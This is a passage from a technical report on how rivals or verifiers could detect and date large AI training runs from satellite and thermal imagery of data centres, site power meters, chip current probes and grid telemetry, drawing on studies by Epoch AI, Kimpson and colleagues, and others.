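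Judging by manufacturers' specifications, a unit's true capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the model's estimate, depending on how the operator runs it. Epoch AI's estimates have fallen between 77% and 118% of the reference values it could find, but it tuned the model using those same values, so errors at a new site could well be larger. Epoch AI also estimates that 80% of IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. For an estimate of 200 MW, the true figure would usually be between about 143 and 280 MW.

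This matters for timing because sites are growing quickly. According to Epoch AI, the record for IT power at a single AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. At that pace, an error of a factor of 1.4 corresponds to about five months of growth. Even with perfectly dated images, a rival estimating when the largest site became big enough for a particular run could be wrong by that much.

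Misidentifying the equipment can cause a much larger error. Epoch AI mistook the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, and the model estimated 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size. Amazon's standard design can hold tens of thousands of chips but has no obvious external fans to count. Epoch AI therefore relies on regulatory filings and other reports to estimate the power of New Carlisle, which uses this design.

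### Vapour, moving fans and heat

High-resolution images sometimes show that a building is operating. Condensed vapour may be visible above a cooling tower, and moving fans can leave coloured ghost images because the satellite records different colours at slightly different moments. A lack of visible vapour is weaker evidence that the building is idle, since vapour condenses visibly only in some weather.

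Thermal images show more directly whether equipment is running. SatVu's image of a large data centre in Rockdale, Texas, distinguishes warm rooftop chillers, transformers and electrical yards from dormant ones. An image like this could show which halls on a campus are active and whether a new phase has started. SatVu describes its data as close to real time, but its announcement gives no capture date for the image, and these claims come from the company selling the product. Epoch AI also uses thermal images from drones to judge when sites are running, but a drone has to get close to the site, which makes it a poor option in a hostile country.

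Thermal images don't show what kind of computing a site is doing. The Rockdale site belongs to a bitcoin mining company, and its chillers would look much the same if it were training a model or serving customers. Epoch AI estimates that AI data centres use 60% to 80% of their capacity on average, across experiments, training and serving users, so a busy hall is normal whatever its chips are doing. Thermal images also can't capture the once-a-second rhythm that Kimpson and colleagues look for at a power meter, because each image records one moment and the cooling system smooths out such rapid changes.

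Thermal images are most useful at a new site. If a hall was cold in March and hot in April, it began operating in between, so no training run could have used it earlier. But a switch to training might barely change the heat from a hall that had already been serving users for a year.

### Huawei's Horinger campus

Permits and chip orders are harder to find in China, so analysts have to rely more on images. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used images and company documents to assess Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia.

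The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. Those in the north zone have few cooling towers, so Cottier and Bye concluded that they probably don't house powerful AI chips. That left four apparently complete buildings with dense cooling equipment, and the cooling model estimated their combined capacity at 286 MW of IT power. In its site record, Epoch AI reduces the campus's capacity to reflect a reported rack occupancy of about 76%. Applying that rate to the four buildings gives about 217 MW, close to the 216 MW the record lists for them. Analysts could not have made this correction from images alone, because a partly empty hall can have a full set of cooling towers.

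The images also show roughly when some buildings began operating. In Epoch AI's record, Building 1 was structurally complete on 24 February 2025 and had moving cooling fans by 11 June. Building 4 took longer to finish. Its missing cooling towers appeared at some point in the nearly nine months between 8 June 2025 and 5 March 2026. On the later date, a crane still stood over the building and no vapour was visible. By 12 May 2026, the fans were moving and cars were parked outside. If Epoch AI read the March and May images correctly, full operation began in the 68 days between them, a much narrower range than the roof rule could give.

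Three of the four buildings were running by August 2026, with an estimated 170 MW of IT power. Cottier and Bye estimated the chips inside by matching each building's opening date with Huawei's chip sales about four months earlier. They arrived at about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs. Together these have the computing capacity of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000.

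Even the lower figure is more than twice the 16,384 H100s on which Meta trained Llama 3, so Horinger could host a run of that size, provided its chips were networked together and available. Huawei's documents don't show whether it does, because they describe servers designed for both large-model training and inference. Cottier and Bye think the campus probably serves a varied set of users. A rival who followed every image of Horinger would know within a few months when each building came into use, but not when any training run took place inside.

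### Missing sites and the 10 MW limit

A rival can follow a site this way only after finding it. Epoch AI's database covers an estimated 46% of world AI computing, at 99 sites with 15.7 GW of IT power. In September, Epoch AI put its coverage at 44%, with 86 sites. The 13 extra sites raised the estimated share by only two percentage points because the world's total was also growing. Epoch AI concentrates on the largest sites and warns that many data centres below 100 MW could add up to a significant amount of computing.

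These smaller sites may still be detectable. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably detect data centres above about 10 MW, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, and may fail below that. They take the figure from a data-centre classifier that Joshua Clymer published in 2025, which found every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below it (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW). The sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the true limit could be anywhere in that range. It could also be higher where data centres are harder to distinguish.

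The cooling equipment gives some independent support for a limit of about this size. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, large cooling towers make economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW. A 10 MW site can fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres, where such towers look out of place. A 1 MW site can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or hotel. A 0.1 MW facility fits in a 12-metre container with no distinctive equipment outside.

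Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the 10 MW figure rests on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. The figure also assumes that nobody is trying to hide a site. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out that deliberate concealment could hide facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think those at the upper end would be difficult to hide.

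The limit will also correspond to more computing as chips become more efficient. The conversion to 10,000 H100-equivalents assumes chips as efficient as the H100. Epoch AI projects that a fourth building at Omaha, due in early 2028, will have about 304,000 H100-equivalents on 79 MW. At that ratio, a 10 MW building would hold about 38,000 H100-equivalents, more than twice the number of H100s that Meta used for Llama 3.

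## Simulated power data: how fast a meter can recognise training

A meter on a site's power supply may show whether the chips are training, which satellite and thermal images can't. In October 2026, Kimpson and colleagues estimated how reliably a meter could recognise the rhythm that a large training job creates in a site's power use. All their power data was simulated because they had no measurements from a real site. Only a verifier or a power supplier could use the method, since it requires a meter at the site.

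### Why training has a rhythm

In synchronised training, each chip uses its own share of a batch of data to calculate how the model's parameters should change. The chips then exchange results, so they all have the same updated parameters before the next batch begins. One such round is called an iteration. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025) uses production data from Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia to describe how a chip draws close to its maximum power while it computes, and can drop almost to idle power while it exchanges results.

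The swings show up at the site's meter because tens of thousands of chips speed up and slow down together. No chip can start the next iteration until the slowest has finished. Choukse and colleagues say the swing at a single data centre can reach tens of megawatts in extreme cases, and *EasyRider* (2026) reports that large clusters may shed 80% to 95% of their load in a fraction of a second. An ordinary cloud data centre runs many millions of small jobs that start at different times, so its total power changes over minutes or hours.

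The simulations typically use a one-second cycle, but real jobs vary widely. Choukse and colleagues give a range from a second or less to tens of seconds, depending on the size of the job. Three jobs in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) took 10 to 16 seconds per iteration, and a grid record described in *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (2026) had a cycle of about 2.5 seconds.

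### Why inference is less regular

Inference also has phases that use more and less power. *From Servers to Sites* (Wilkins, Kazhamiaka and Rajagopal, 2026) reports that a chip uses 80% to 90% of its maximum power while it reads the user's prompt, then 40% to 60% while it writes the answer. But the timing of these phases depends on when requests arrive and how long the answers are. Serving software also adds new requests to a batch as old ones finish, so a chip is often reading one prompt while it answers several others.

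Across a whole site, these irregular changes tend to cancel out. Wilkins and colleagues simulated a hall of 240 servers and found that the ratio of power variation to average power was 0.583 for one server and 0.127 for the site. In general, the combined fluctuation of *M* independent servers grows with the square root of *M*, while that of *M* synchronised servers grows in proportion to *M*. The combined fluctuation of 10,000 servers is therefore 100 times that of one server if they are independent and 10,000 times if they are synchronised.

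Inference can also produce a repeating power pattern. *LLM-PowerTrace* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) measured chips that always had a fixed number of requests in progress. Those requests tended to start together and finish at similar times, and then a new group replaced them, so the power pattern repeated with each group. A site working through a long list of similar requests, such as a large batch of test questions, could therefore be easier to mistake for a training site than one serving the public would be.

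### How the detector follows the rhythm

The rhythm of a real training run changes speed because one slow component delays every chip. Kimpson and colleagues cite cases in which overheating chips or congested network links cut throughput by tens of percent for tens of seconds to hours. A test that looks for a strong signal at one fixed frequency can then fail to detect the rhythm, so the researchers borrowed a method from sonar and gravitational-wave searches that follows a signal as its frequency drifts.

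The detector works on one 300-second window of meter readings at a time. It subtracts the average power and cuts the window into 36 frames of 16 seconds, each overlapping the next by half.

For each frame, the detector calculates a spectrum, which gives the strength of the power fluctuations at different frequencies. A 16-second frame can separate frequencies 1/16 hertz (Hz, or cycles per second) apart, and the detector uses the 23 frequency bins between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz. These correspond to iterations lasting about 0.6 to 3.3 seconds.

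It then compares each bin with the rest of its frame:

L(k, j) = ln S(k, j) − ln M(j)

L is the contrast, S(k, j) is the strength of the fluctuations in bin k of frame j, and M(j) is the median strength across the bins in that frame. A bin at the median has a contrast of zero, and one three times as strong has a contrast of ln 3, or about 1.1. We compare each frame with its own median so that a general increase in fluctuations doesn't look like a rhythm.

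The last step is to look for a bright line that runs through all the frames and moves only slowly. A possible line, or path, consists of one bin k(j) from each frame. The detector's score is that of the best path:

V = (1/N) × max { Σ L(k(j), j) − λ × Σ |k(j) − k(j−1)| }

The detector adds up the contrast along a path and subtracts a penalty, λ, for every bin the path moves between one frame and the next. It takes the path with the highest total and divides that total by the number of frames, N. Kimpson and colleagues set λ to 1, so moving by one bin raises the total only if it adds more than 1 in contrast, in that frame or later ones. If the gain comes from a single frame, the new bin has to be at least 2.7 times as strong as the old one.

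With 23 bins and 36 frames, there are about 10^49 possible paths. The detector can avoid checking them individually by using the Viterbi algorithm, which keeps only the best path to each bin at each frame. This works because the best path to any bin must extend the best path to some bin in the previous frame.

A positive score isn't enough to show training, because the best path through random noise can also score above zero. One simulated inference window scored 0.73 because its best path linked chance fluctuations. The threshold for reporting training was about 0.91, which a perfectly steady line would reach only if it were about 2.5 times as strong as the median (e^0.91 ≈ 2.5).

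### Detection rates in the simulation

One dominant job uses 90% of the simulated site's AI computing power. Four small training runs and four fine-tuning jobs, which adapt finished models, share the rest. Kimpson and colleagues generated 200 windows in which the dominant job was training and 200 in which it was inference. Both sets included the small jobs, so the detector had to distinguish a large training run from inference with some minor training alongside it. They set the threshold so that at most two of the 200 inference windows exceeded it, a false-alarm rate of at most 1%.

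The detector found every training run when the rhythm drifted by up to 0.4 Hz, 99% at 0.8 Hz and 96% at 1.5 Hz. A drift of 1.5 Hz is much larger than the slowdowns cited in the paper would cause, since a 30% slowdown in a once-a-second rhythm would move it by only 0.3 Hz. A simpler test that looked for one fixed peak found 98% of runs with no drift, but only 59% at 0.1 Hz and 23% at 0.4 Hz.

These figures are for runs that nobody tried to hide. Disguise can delay detection or sometimes prevent it, at a cost in extra computing.

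The simulation of training has a reasonable basis in published measurements. Ko and Zhu (2025) built it for *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* to study how AI data centres affect the grid. In their model, training runs 0.5 to 1.5 iterations a second, computes for 55% to 80% of each iteration, and draws about 30% less power while the chips exchange results. Ko and Zhu took these values from studies of chips and servers and from reports of grid disturbances, because measurements from the newest AI sites were not public. The 30% drop looks conservative next to the 80% to 95% drops in *EasyRider*. If real drops are usually deeper than 30%, the rhythm should be easier to detect than in the simulation.

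The simulation of inference is weaker. Ko and Zhu didn't model inference, so Kimpson and colleagues wrote their own simulation from published descriptions of serving software and did not check it against measured power. They did make it difficult for the detector. The simulated job's power fluctuates like that of one large server, without the cancellation that Wilkins and colleagues found across many servers, and its total fluctuation in the detector's range is greater than that of training. But the fluctuations don't repeat at regular intervals, so the results are little help in estimating how often real inference would set off the detector, particularly inference with the repeating power pattern that Wang and colleagues measured.

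### What the meter needs

Kimpson and colleagues repeated the test with slower meters and with meters that average their readings over longer periods.

| Readings per second | Averaging period | Training windows detected |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 20 | None | Nearly all |
| 1 | None | 33% |
| 0.5 | None | No better than chance |
| 20 | 0.5 seconds | 94% |
| 20 | 1 second | 32% |

They conclude that a meter should take at least two readings a second and average over no more than half a second. Their headline figure of 96% comes from the faster meter without averaging, at the worst drift they tried. Averaging over half a second gave a slightly lower figure, even without that drift.

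Averaging matters because it mixes the high and low parts of each cycle. For a smooth cycle of frequency f, a meter that averages over τ seconds keeps this fraction of the swing:

sin(πfτ) / (πfτ)

For a one-second cycle, half-second averaging keeps 64% of the swing. One-second averaging removes it completely, because every reading covers one full cycle.

The minimum of two readings a second depends on the simulated meter not filtering out fast signals before sampling. At that rate, any rhythm faster than 1 Hz appears at a false, lower frequency. A 1.3 Hz rhythm, for example, appears at 0.7 Hz, where the detector can still find it. Many meters filter out such fast signals to avoid this error, and one with a sharp filter would need about 3.4 readings a second to cover the detector's full range. Ten readings a second would be safer and is still a modest rate for a power meter. The electrical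 equipment between the chips and the meter also has to let the power swing through.

Ordinary utility data is far less detailed than this. Choukse and colleagues note that utilities compare planned and actual power use over intervals of five to 15 minutes. A five-minute average covers about 300 cycles of a once-a-second rhythm, so it removes nearly all trace of it. To detect the rhythm, a power supplier would have to install a faster meter or keep more detailed readings than it needs for scheduling. Kimpson and colleagues suggest that a verifier could add such a meter to an existing site, for instance by clamping it around an input cable.

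A better meter would not help with training whose iterations are too slow for the detector's range. The three jobs with iterations of 10 to 16 seconds fall well outside it, and so does much of the range that Choukse and colleagues report for large jobs. This gap is serious because the runs that matter most to a rival are large. Kimpson and colleagues note that a verifier could search lower frequencies by using longer frames. At the bottom of the present range, a 16-second frame contains about five cycles. To contain five cycles of a 16-second iteration, a frame would have to last 80 seconds, and recognition from 36 half-overlapping frames would need about 25 minutes of data instead of five. This assumes that the detector would work equally well at low frequencies, which Kimpson and colleagues did not test.

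### False alarms and the time to confirm

A false-alarm rate of 1% is too high for a detector that makes a new decision every five minutes. There are 288 five-minute windows in a day:

288 × 0.01 = 2.88 false alarms per site per day

A verifier watching 100 sites, none of them training, would get 288 false alarms a day. If the windows were independent, about 94% of the sites would have at least one a day. The 1% false-alarm rate is a rough estimate because it comes from only 200 inference windows. The true rate could plausibly be from 0.3% to 3.6%, or between about one and ten false alarms per site per day.

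Real training is easy to distinguish from occasional false alarms if it continues. At the lowest detection rate for an undisguised run, 96%, a full day of training would set off the detector in about 276 windows. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combine the windows into one running test. They compare each window's score with 5,000 simulated inference windows to get p, roughly the share of inference windows that score at least as high. Each window then receives a factor:

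e = 1 / (2√p)

The test multiplies the factors together and raises an alarm when the product exceeds 1,000. A window that scores in the top 1% has a factor of 5, while a middling inference window, with p at 0.5, has a factor of about 0.7. The product therefore exceeds 1,000 only after repeated high scores.

This rule limits false alarms however long the verifier watches. For inference, the factors average 1 or slightly less, so the product does not tend to grow. By Ville's inequality, the chance that it ever exceeds 1,000 is therefore at most 0.1%. In 2,000 simulated days without a large training run, the test raised three false alarms (0.15%, with a 95% interval from 0.05% to 0.44%). A verifier who started a new test at each of 100 sites every day would expect about one false alarm every ten days.

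The price is a longer wait. Even if a window scores higher than all 5,000 comparison windows, its factor is only about 35, so one window can never raise the alarm. The wait depends on how strongly the training windows stand out:

| Score of each training window | Windows needed | Time to alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Above all 5,000 inference windows | 2 | 10 minutes |
| In the top 0.2% | 3 | 15 minutes |
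| In the top 1% | 5 | 25 minutes |
| In the top 5% | 9 | 45 minutes |

An undisguised run should usually be in the first three rows, since at least 96% of its windows score in about the top 1%.

These times assume that the test starts when training does, as in the simulated days. A verifier who wants to catch the start of a run has to begin watching earlier, and inference during that time gradually lowers the product. A typical day of inference would reduce it from 1 to about 10^−24. If training then began, even the strongest possible windows would take about 90 minutes to bring the product above 1,000, and windows that barely reached the top 1% would take more than three hours. After a month of inference alone, the strongest windows would take about a day and a half.

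Restarting the test every day prevents most of this delay. If training begins late in the day, a new test soon starts, so the longest wait is roughly 90 minutes for the strongest windows and three hours for windows at the top 1%. More frequent restarts would shorten the wait but allow more false alarms. For a rival that needs weeks to react, a daily restart is probably good enough.

The 0.1% limit also depends on windows being independent, or at least on their false alarms not coming in long clusters. Kimpson and colleagues warn that a background job lasting for weeks could cause such clusters at a real site. They recommend setting the threshold from power data collected at the site when no training was running, or from artificial data based on each recording. The first option requires the verifier to know of a period without training.

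### What the meter can date

After an alarm, the verifier can look back through the stored readings to find the first window in the series of high scores. The training rhythm probably began in that window or late in the one before, which places the start within about ten minutes, though the reporting delay could still be three hours. The satellite images of Horinger, by comparison, narrowed the opening of one building only to a 68-day range.

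The ten minutes apply to the rhythm of the training iterations, which doesn't exactly match the run. A large job can spend hours initialising before its first iteration, and the meter readings would show only when the iterations began. The rhythm also stops whenever the job fails, so a run interrupted as often as Llama 3's would appear to start nearly eight times a day. A verifier might treat gaps of less than a day as interruptions, but that rule would fail for a planned pause like OpenAI's two-week halt.

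The speed of the rhythm may help connect the pieces. It depends on the model size, the batch size, how the developer divides the work, and the hardware. A job that resumes from a checkpoint with the same settings should therefore return at about the same speed, while a different job may not. This is only a clue, because a developer can change the batch size or add chips partway through a run, and two separate jobs can have similar speeds.

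Kimpson and colleagues tested how often other periodic work passes for training. They gave the verifier more powerful tools, including a classifier that combined the path score with seven other measures of the power signal, and set a false-alarm rate of 1% against ordinary inference. They then tried five loads that train no model. One carried out every step of training but discarded the updates, and another only calculated the updates. The other three were a repeating computation unrelated to AI, a cycling power controller, and inference with requests arriving in regular bursts. Every version of the classifier labelled each of the five loads as training at least 97% of the time.

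Combining windows doesn't solve this problem, because a periodic load that runs all day produces high scores all day. A faster meter wouldn't distinguish training from the job that discards its updates either, since both perform the same calculations and draw the same power. Kimpson and colleagues suggest keeping a list of known rhythms for each site, as gravitational-wave researchers do for interference from their instruments. The verifier would need access to the site's hardware to compile this list. In practice, an alarm is a reason to ask the operator for job logs or an explanation, so how soon a verifier can say that a run has begun depends on how quickly the operator answers.

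The verifier may also allow some training at the site, such as fine-tuning or runs below an agreed size. The rhythm doesn't show how much computing a run uses, so a permitted run could set off the same alarm as a prohibited one.

The end of a run is harder to date than its start. When the rhythm stops for good, the verifier knows that a synchronised job has finished, but the developer may only have moved from pretraining to post-training. During RL, which consists partly of inference, the power draw might alternate between irregular inference and short bursts of training, perhaps too slowly for the detector to recognise. Kimpson and colleagues did not simulate RL, so their results support dating the end of pretraining but not the end of the whole run.

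## Power measurements on real chips and grids

Real power measurements support parts of the simulation, but they come from either single chips or whole data centres. Researchers have measured the chips in laboratories, where they know exactly what each chip is doing. Utilities have recorded the data centres' power draw from the grid, usually without knowing what the chips inside are doing. The ideal test would compare months of power readings from a large site with its job logs, but operators rarely release either.

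### One chip for five seconds

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) tested whether power alone reveals what kind of work a chip is doing. They clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and took ten million readings a second for five seconds at a time. Their 930 recordings covered 17 openly available language models, with 4 to 21 billion parameters, and 25 conditions unrelated to AI, including an idle chip. Training accounted for 510 of the recordings, ten for each model in each of three common set-ups.

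A classifier then sorted the recordings into training, inference and other work. It used 30 features of the signal, most of which described its frequencies and none of which depended on its overall strength. It was right 97% of the time on models that were not in its training data. Its F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false reports, averaged 0.955 across the three classes.

Training stood out mainly because of the optimizer update, the point in each step when the chip rewrites the model's parameters. Gargiulo and Kulp expect memory speed to limit this stage, so the chip briefly draws less power. Inference has no equivalent stage. The simulated site detector relies on the pauses when many chips exchange results, which don't occur when a chip works alone. The experiment is therefore separate evidence that training has a recognizable effect on power use, not a test of the site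 detector.

Gargiulo and Kulp also tried four ways of disguising training, which slowed it by 28% to 69%. They trained the classifier on three disguises at a time and tested it on the one left out. It caught at least 99% of the recordings for three of the disguises and 48% to 88% for the other. An extra test raised the detection rate for that disguise to at least 98%.

### Comparing current with declared work

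Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used a similar probe on an H200, but to test whether the chip was doing only what its operator had declared. Kimpson built the detector from recordings of three permitted activities: idling, reading prompts and writing answers. The recordings included no AI training. The detector checked the current in five-second windows that started one second apart, and raised an alarm when three of five consecutive windows did not resemble the permitted activities.

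Kimpson collected 23.4 hours of current measurements in total. On the test day, 192 short training episodes, each lasting from five seconds to four minutes, ran between periods of ordinary inference. The recording cut four episodes short, and the monitor detected the other 188. The median detection delay was 3.0 seconds, excluding 47 episodes that began while an alarm was already on. A verifier with such a probe could date the start of training on that chip to within seconds.

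An alarm here means the work is undeclared, but it may not be training. Undeclared work unrelated to AI kept the monitor in alarm 99.8% of the time. So, as with an alarm from a site meter, the next step is to ask the operator for an explanation.

The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work on one chip. At that rate, 10,000 chips would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day. The estimate is rough because the chip was idle for all but about half an hour of the 8.8 hours. For inference alone, the data can't rule out a rate of six false alarms an hour.

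Ordinary work can also look different from one day to the next. Kimpson's test detector, built from about four minutes of recordings of one inference job, flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days. Recording over several sessions reduced this problem. But the experiment used one model with only 168 million parameters, and a commercial site would have to record far more kinds of work.

### From one chip to a whole site

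The 97% accuracy may not carry over to other set-ups. Kimpson ran two of Gargiulo and Kulp's published classifiers on the new recordings. One, which had learned from examples of both ordinary and disguised training, labelled every window of prompt reading as training. At a site that served users all day, that classifier could have reported training almost everywhere. The two studies used the same chip model, but different sampling rates and somewhat different features.

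A verifier wouldn't need a probe on every chip. If a training run occupies a tenth of a site's chips, the chance that at least one of *n* randomly placed probes lands on it is:

1 − 0.9^*n*

This reaches 99% with 44 probes, about four of which would be on the run. If the classifier also mislabelled 3% of recordings from the other 40 chips, it would typically report training on one of those too. Repeating the measurement would distinguish the false reports from the real ones if the errors were random. It wouldn't help if the classifier always mislabelled a particular inference job as training, because that job might be running on hundreds of chips.

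Five-second recordings may also be too short for the largest jobs. Every training recording in Gargiulo and Kulp's collection contained at least one complete optimizer update, but in a job that takes 10 to 16 seconds per iteration, most five-second recordings would contain none. Longer recordings would easily solve this.

The size of the job is harder to infer, because measurements of a single chip give little indication of it. Fine-tuning a small model on one chip and pretraining a frontier model on 100,000 could both be labeled "training". Probes on many chips might show optimizer updates at the same moments, which would suggest one large job, but neither study measured several chips at once. Both methods also need physical access to the servers, so only a verifier or the site's operator can use them.

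### Power swings at real sites

At the next scale up, Vercellino, Willard and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*, recorded the power of up to 16 servers with four H100s each, or 64 chips in total, ten times a second. In both of their training jobs, the size of the fluctuations grew in proportion to the number of servers, as expected of synchronised machines. This supports one of the main assumptions behind the site detector. In the language-model job, the training pattern appeared only after about three minutes of loading, so the power signal lags behind the launch even in a small job.

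Vercellino and colleagues also simulated power profiles for whole facilities, using the smaller measurements. They point out that a real profile published by large cloud companies covers only a few minutes and omits the actual power level. NASPI (2026), a forum for specialists in grid measurement, reports that an attendee at a March 2026 webinar said very few profiles from actual facilities were public.

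The best exception comes from Dominion Energy, a utility in Virginia. *Discerning Real-World Data Center Load Behavior* (Mishra, Pudasaini et al., 2026) analysed about a year of grid records for a 100 MW data centre. In July 2025, a nearby power line went out of service, and the power on another line began to swing by 10 to 15 MW. Earlier records showed that the data centre had already been producing swings at the same frequency, about 0.4 cycles a second, and that the outage had only concentrated their effect on one line. The swings looked like a dangerous grid instability caused by the outage, partly because they had paused shortly before it.

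The full record contained several rhythms, each lasting at least several days before another replaced it. The most common was 0.2 Hz. The main rhythm from June to early September 2024 was 0.7 Hz, which never recurred. The 0.4 Hz rhythm appeared only after the site had been running for nearly a year.

This is the strongest public evidence that a utility can see a data centre's computing rhythm without entering the building, but the rhythm is hard to interpret. A second Dominion paper describes the site as an AI training load, but neither paper compares the patterns with job logs. A change from 0.2 to 0.4 Hz could be a new training run, a new batch size in an existing run, or a different customer. The swings were 10% to 15% of the site's rated power, while the simulation in the previous section assumed a drop of about 30%. The most common rhythm was also below the simulated detector's range,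 although weaker harmonics at multiples of 0.2 Hz might still have triggered the detector.

The second paper, *When AI Data Center Dynamics Shift* (Mishra, Delaree and colleagues, 2026), describes a way to find when the changes happened. The method divides a record into one-minute windows, starting every 30 seconds, and measures the strength of the fluctuations at 900 frequencies in each. It then reduces these measurements to a few patterns and looks for abrupt changes in them. A penalty for each extra boundary keeps it from splitting the record into too many segments.

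In 1,000 simulated records, the method located the change to within about 30 seconds. In three hours of real data from July 2025, it found ten boundaries, which enclosed all five bursts of a faster fluctuation. The method works only on a finished record, but a utility could run it every night and learn by morning when a site's power fluctuations had changed.

Larger sites can produce much larger swings. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid, warns that a large data centre's demand may fall by 300 MW within moments and return as quickly, according to E&E News' *AI power demand creates ‘high likelihood, high impact’ grid risks*. *Active Filter Design for Buffering Datacenter-Scale Power Fluctuations from Training AI* (2026) reports changes of up to 193.7 MW per second in a power trace derived from an H100 training job.

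### Equipment that smooths the signal

Such swings can damage generators, so grid companies have begun to limit them. Chatterjee, Follum and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement Adequacy for Monitoring Data Center Oscillations*, list several proposed rules. The Texas grid operator's would prohibit repeated changes of more than 10 MW within five seconds, and a transmission company in the Midwest would allow swings of up to 25 MW. Southern Company already applies a limit of 10 MW to slow fluctuations, according to *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?*

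These limits are in megawatts, so they are hardest for the largest sites to meet. If a 1 GW site's power draw would otherwise swing by 30%, or 300 MW, the site has to remove about 97% of the swing to stay within a 10 MW limit. *Source Side Mitigation of AI Datacenter Power Fluctuations* (2026) lists three ways to do this: changes to the training software, power controls on the chips, and batteries or other storage in the racks.

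*EasyRider* describes a rack power supply that uses filters and batteries to spread a sudden drop in power over 30 seconds or more. As a rough example, a simple filter that completes 95% of a change in 30 seconds would leave under 2% of a power swing that repeats every second and about 25% of one that repeats every 16 seconds. Other equipment smooths power less. *Communication Delay Robust Control of BESS for AI Training Load Smoothing* (2026) cites a finding that one type of grid battery can offset only 40% to 60% of the fluctuations. At the Dominion site, that would leave fluctuations of 4 to 9 MW.

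A smaller swing may still be detectable. The simulated detector of Kimpson and colleagues compares the rhythm with fluctuations at nearby frequencies, and a filter also weakens those fluctuations if they come from the same racks. The filter doesn't weaken fluctuations from the cooling equipment or errors in the meter, so a heavily smoothed rhythm may be too weak to distinguish from them. Nobody has published a test of this at a real site.

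The same rules may also lead to better measurements, because a utility needs a meter fast enough to record five-second swings to enforce a limit on them. A weaker signal at a site with a fast meter is more useful to a verifier than a strong signal at a site that lacks one.

### What the utility and the grid operator can see

According to *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, about 85% of American commercial meters are smart meters that record only every 15 minutes or every hour. Averaging over such long periods removes almost all trace of the training rhythm.

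A lasting jump in load remains visible. Suppose a site's demand rises from 60 MW to 85 MW at 10:07. The reading for 10:00 to 10:15 is then:

(7 × 60 + 8 × 85) / 15 ≈ 73.3 MW

The next reading is 85 MW. If the utility assumes that power rose in a single jump, it can calculate from these readings that the jump happened at 10:07. A gradual increase would be harder to date, but the readings would still place most of it within about 15 minutes.

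The cause of the jump is much less certain. The site could have switched on new servers, gained a customer or started a training run. A switch from inference to training might also show up. Vercellino and colleagues cite measurements showing that training clusters had about 3% of their power capacity unused at peak, compared with about 21% for inference. But a hall already busy with experiments could begin a final training run with almost no change in its average load. Interval readings also give the site's total energy use, but Kimpson, Baker and Graham found in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) that power totals alone only weakly limit how much computing could be hidden.

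Grid operators have faster data from their ordinary telemetry, known as SCADA, which updates every one to five seconds. An operator who gets a reading every second could follow the 0.2 and 0.4 Hz rhythms at Dominion's site but would misread the 0.7 Hz one, while an operator who gets a reading every five seconds could follow none of them.

Synchrophasors, which report 30 to 120 times a second, can follow all three. They have trouble only with much faster fluctuations. Chatterjee and colleagues report that in October 2024 a synchrophasor in Texas showed a cryptocurrency mine's power oscillating at 7.5 Hz, while a faster recorder showed about 23 Hz and a swing twice as large. Training cycles, at roughly 0.1 to 1 Hz, are well within the range of synchrophasors.

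Grid operators might also notice a training run that spans several sites. Chaudhary, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry*, point out that standard alarms check one substation at a time. Their method measures how much of the fluctuation at several substations follows a shared pattern. For *N* sites with equal fluctuations and a correlation of *ρ* between each pair, the index is:

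SI = (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*) / *N*

For three sites, the index is 0.33 if they are unrelated, 0.87 if their correlation is 0.8, and 1 if they are perfectly correlated. The method also identifies the substations involved. Chaudhary and colleagues tested it only on a simulated grid and assumed synchronised episodes of 10 to 30 seconds, which is longer than many training iterations.

Even fast grid data may not show why a data center's demand fell. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* notes that a pause in computing and a switch to backup power can look identical from outside. A drop might mean that a training run has ended or that the site has switched to its batteries.

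### Distant sensors

A rival without access to the utility's data could try to measure the effects from farther away, since some disturbances travel long distances. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) reports that a faulty steam turbine in Florida caused a 200 MW oscillation in 2019 that reached New England at 50 MW. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* reports that about 3.8 GW of data-centre demand in Virginia switched to backup power on 22 July 2026. Ting Labs, which sells electrical sensors, says its network of 1.4 million devices detected the effects across the eastern grid.

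The rhythmic power swings of a typical training run are far weaker. The 10 to 15 MW swings at the Dominion site spread over so many lines that they did not significantly affect even the nearest power plant. A gigawatt site that doesn't smooth its power draw might be detectable from farther away, but the new limits make such sites less likely. Anyone using a distant sensor would also have to work out which of many data centres was responsible.

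| Source of data | Typical readings | What they can show | How closely they date a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on a chip | Thousands to millions per second | The kind of work on that chip | Seconds |
| Fast meter at the site | At least two per second | A training-like rhythm | About ten minutes in simulation |
| Utility's smart meter | Every 15 minutes or hour | A lasting jump in load | About one reading |
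| Grid operator's SCADA | Every 1 to 5 seconds | A jump, and some slow rhythms | Seconds for a clear jump |
| Grid operator's synchrophasors | 30 to 120 per second | The rhythm and changes in it | About 30 seconds, after the event |
| Distant sensor | Varies | Very large disturbances | Seconds, but probably nothing from a normal run |

### How long the data take to reach a rival

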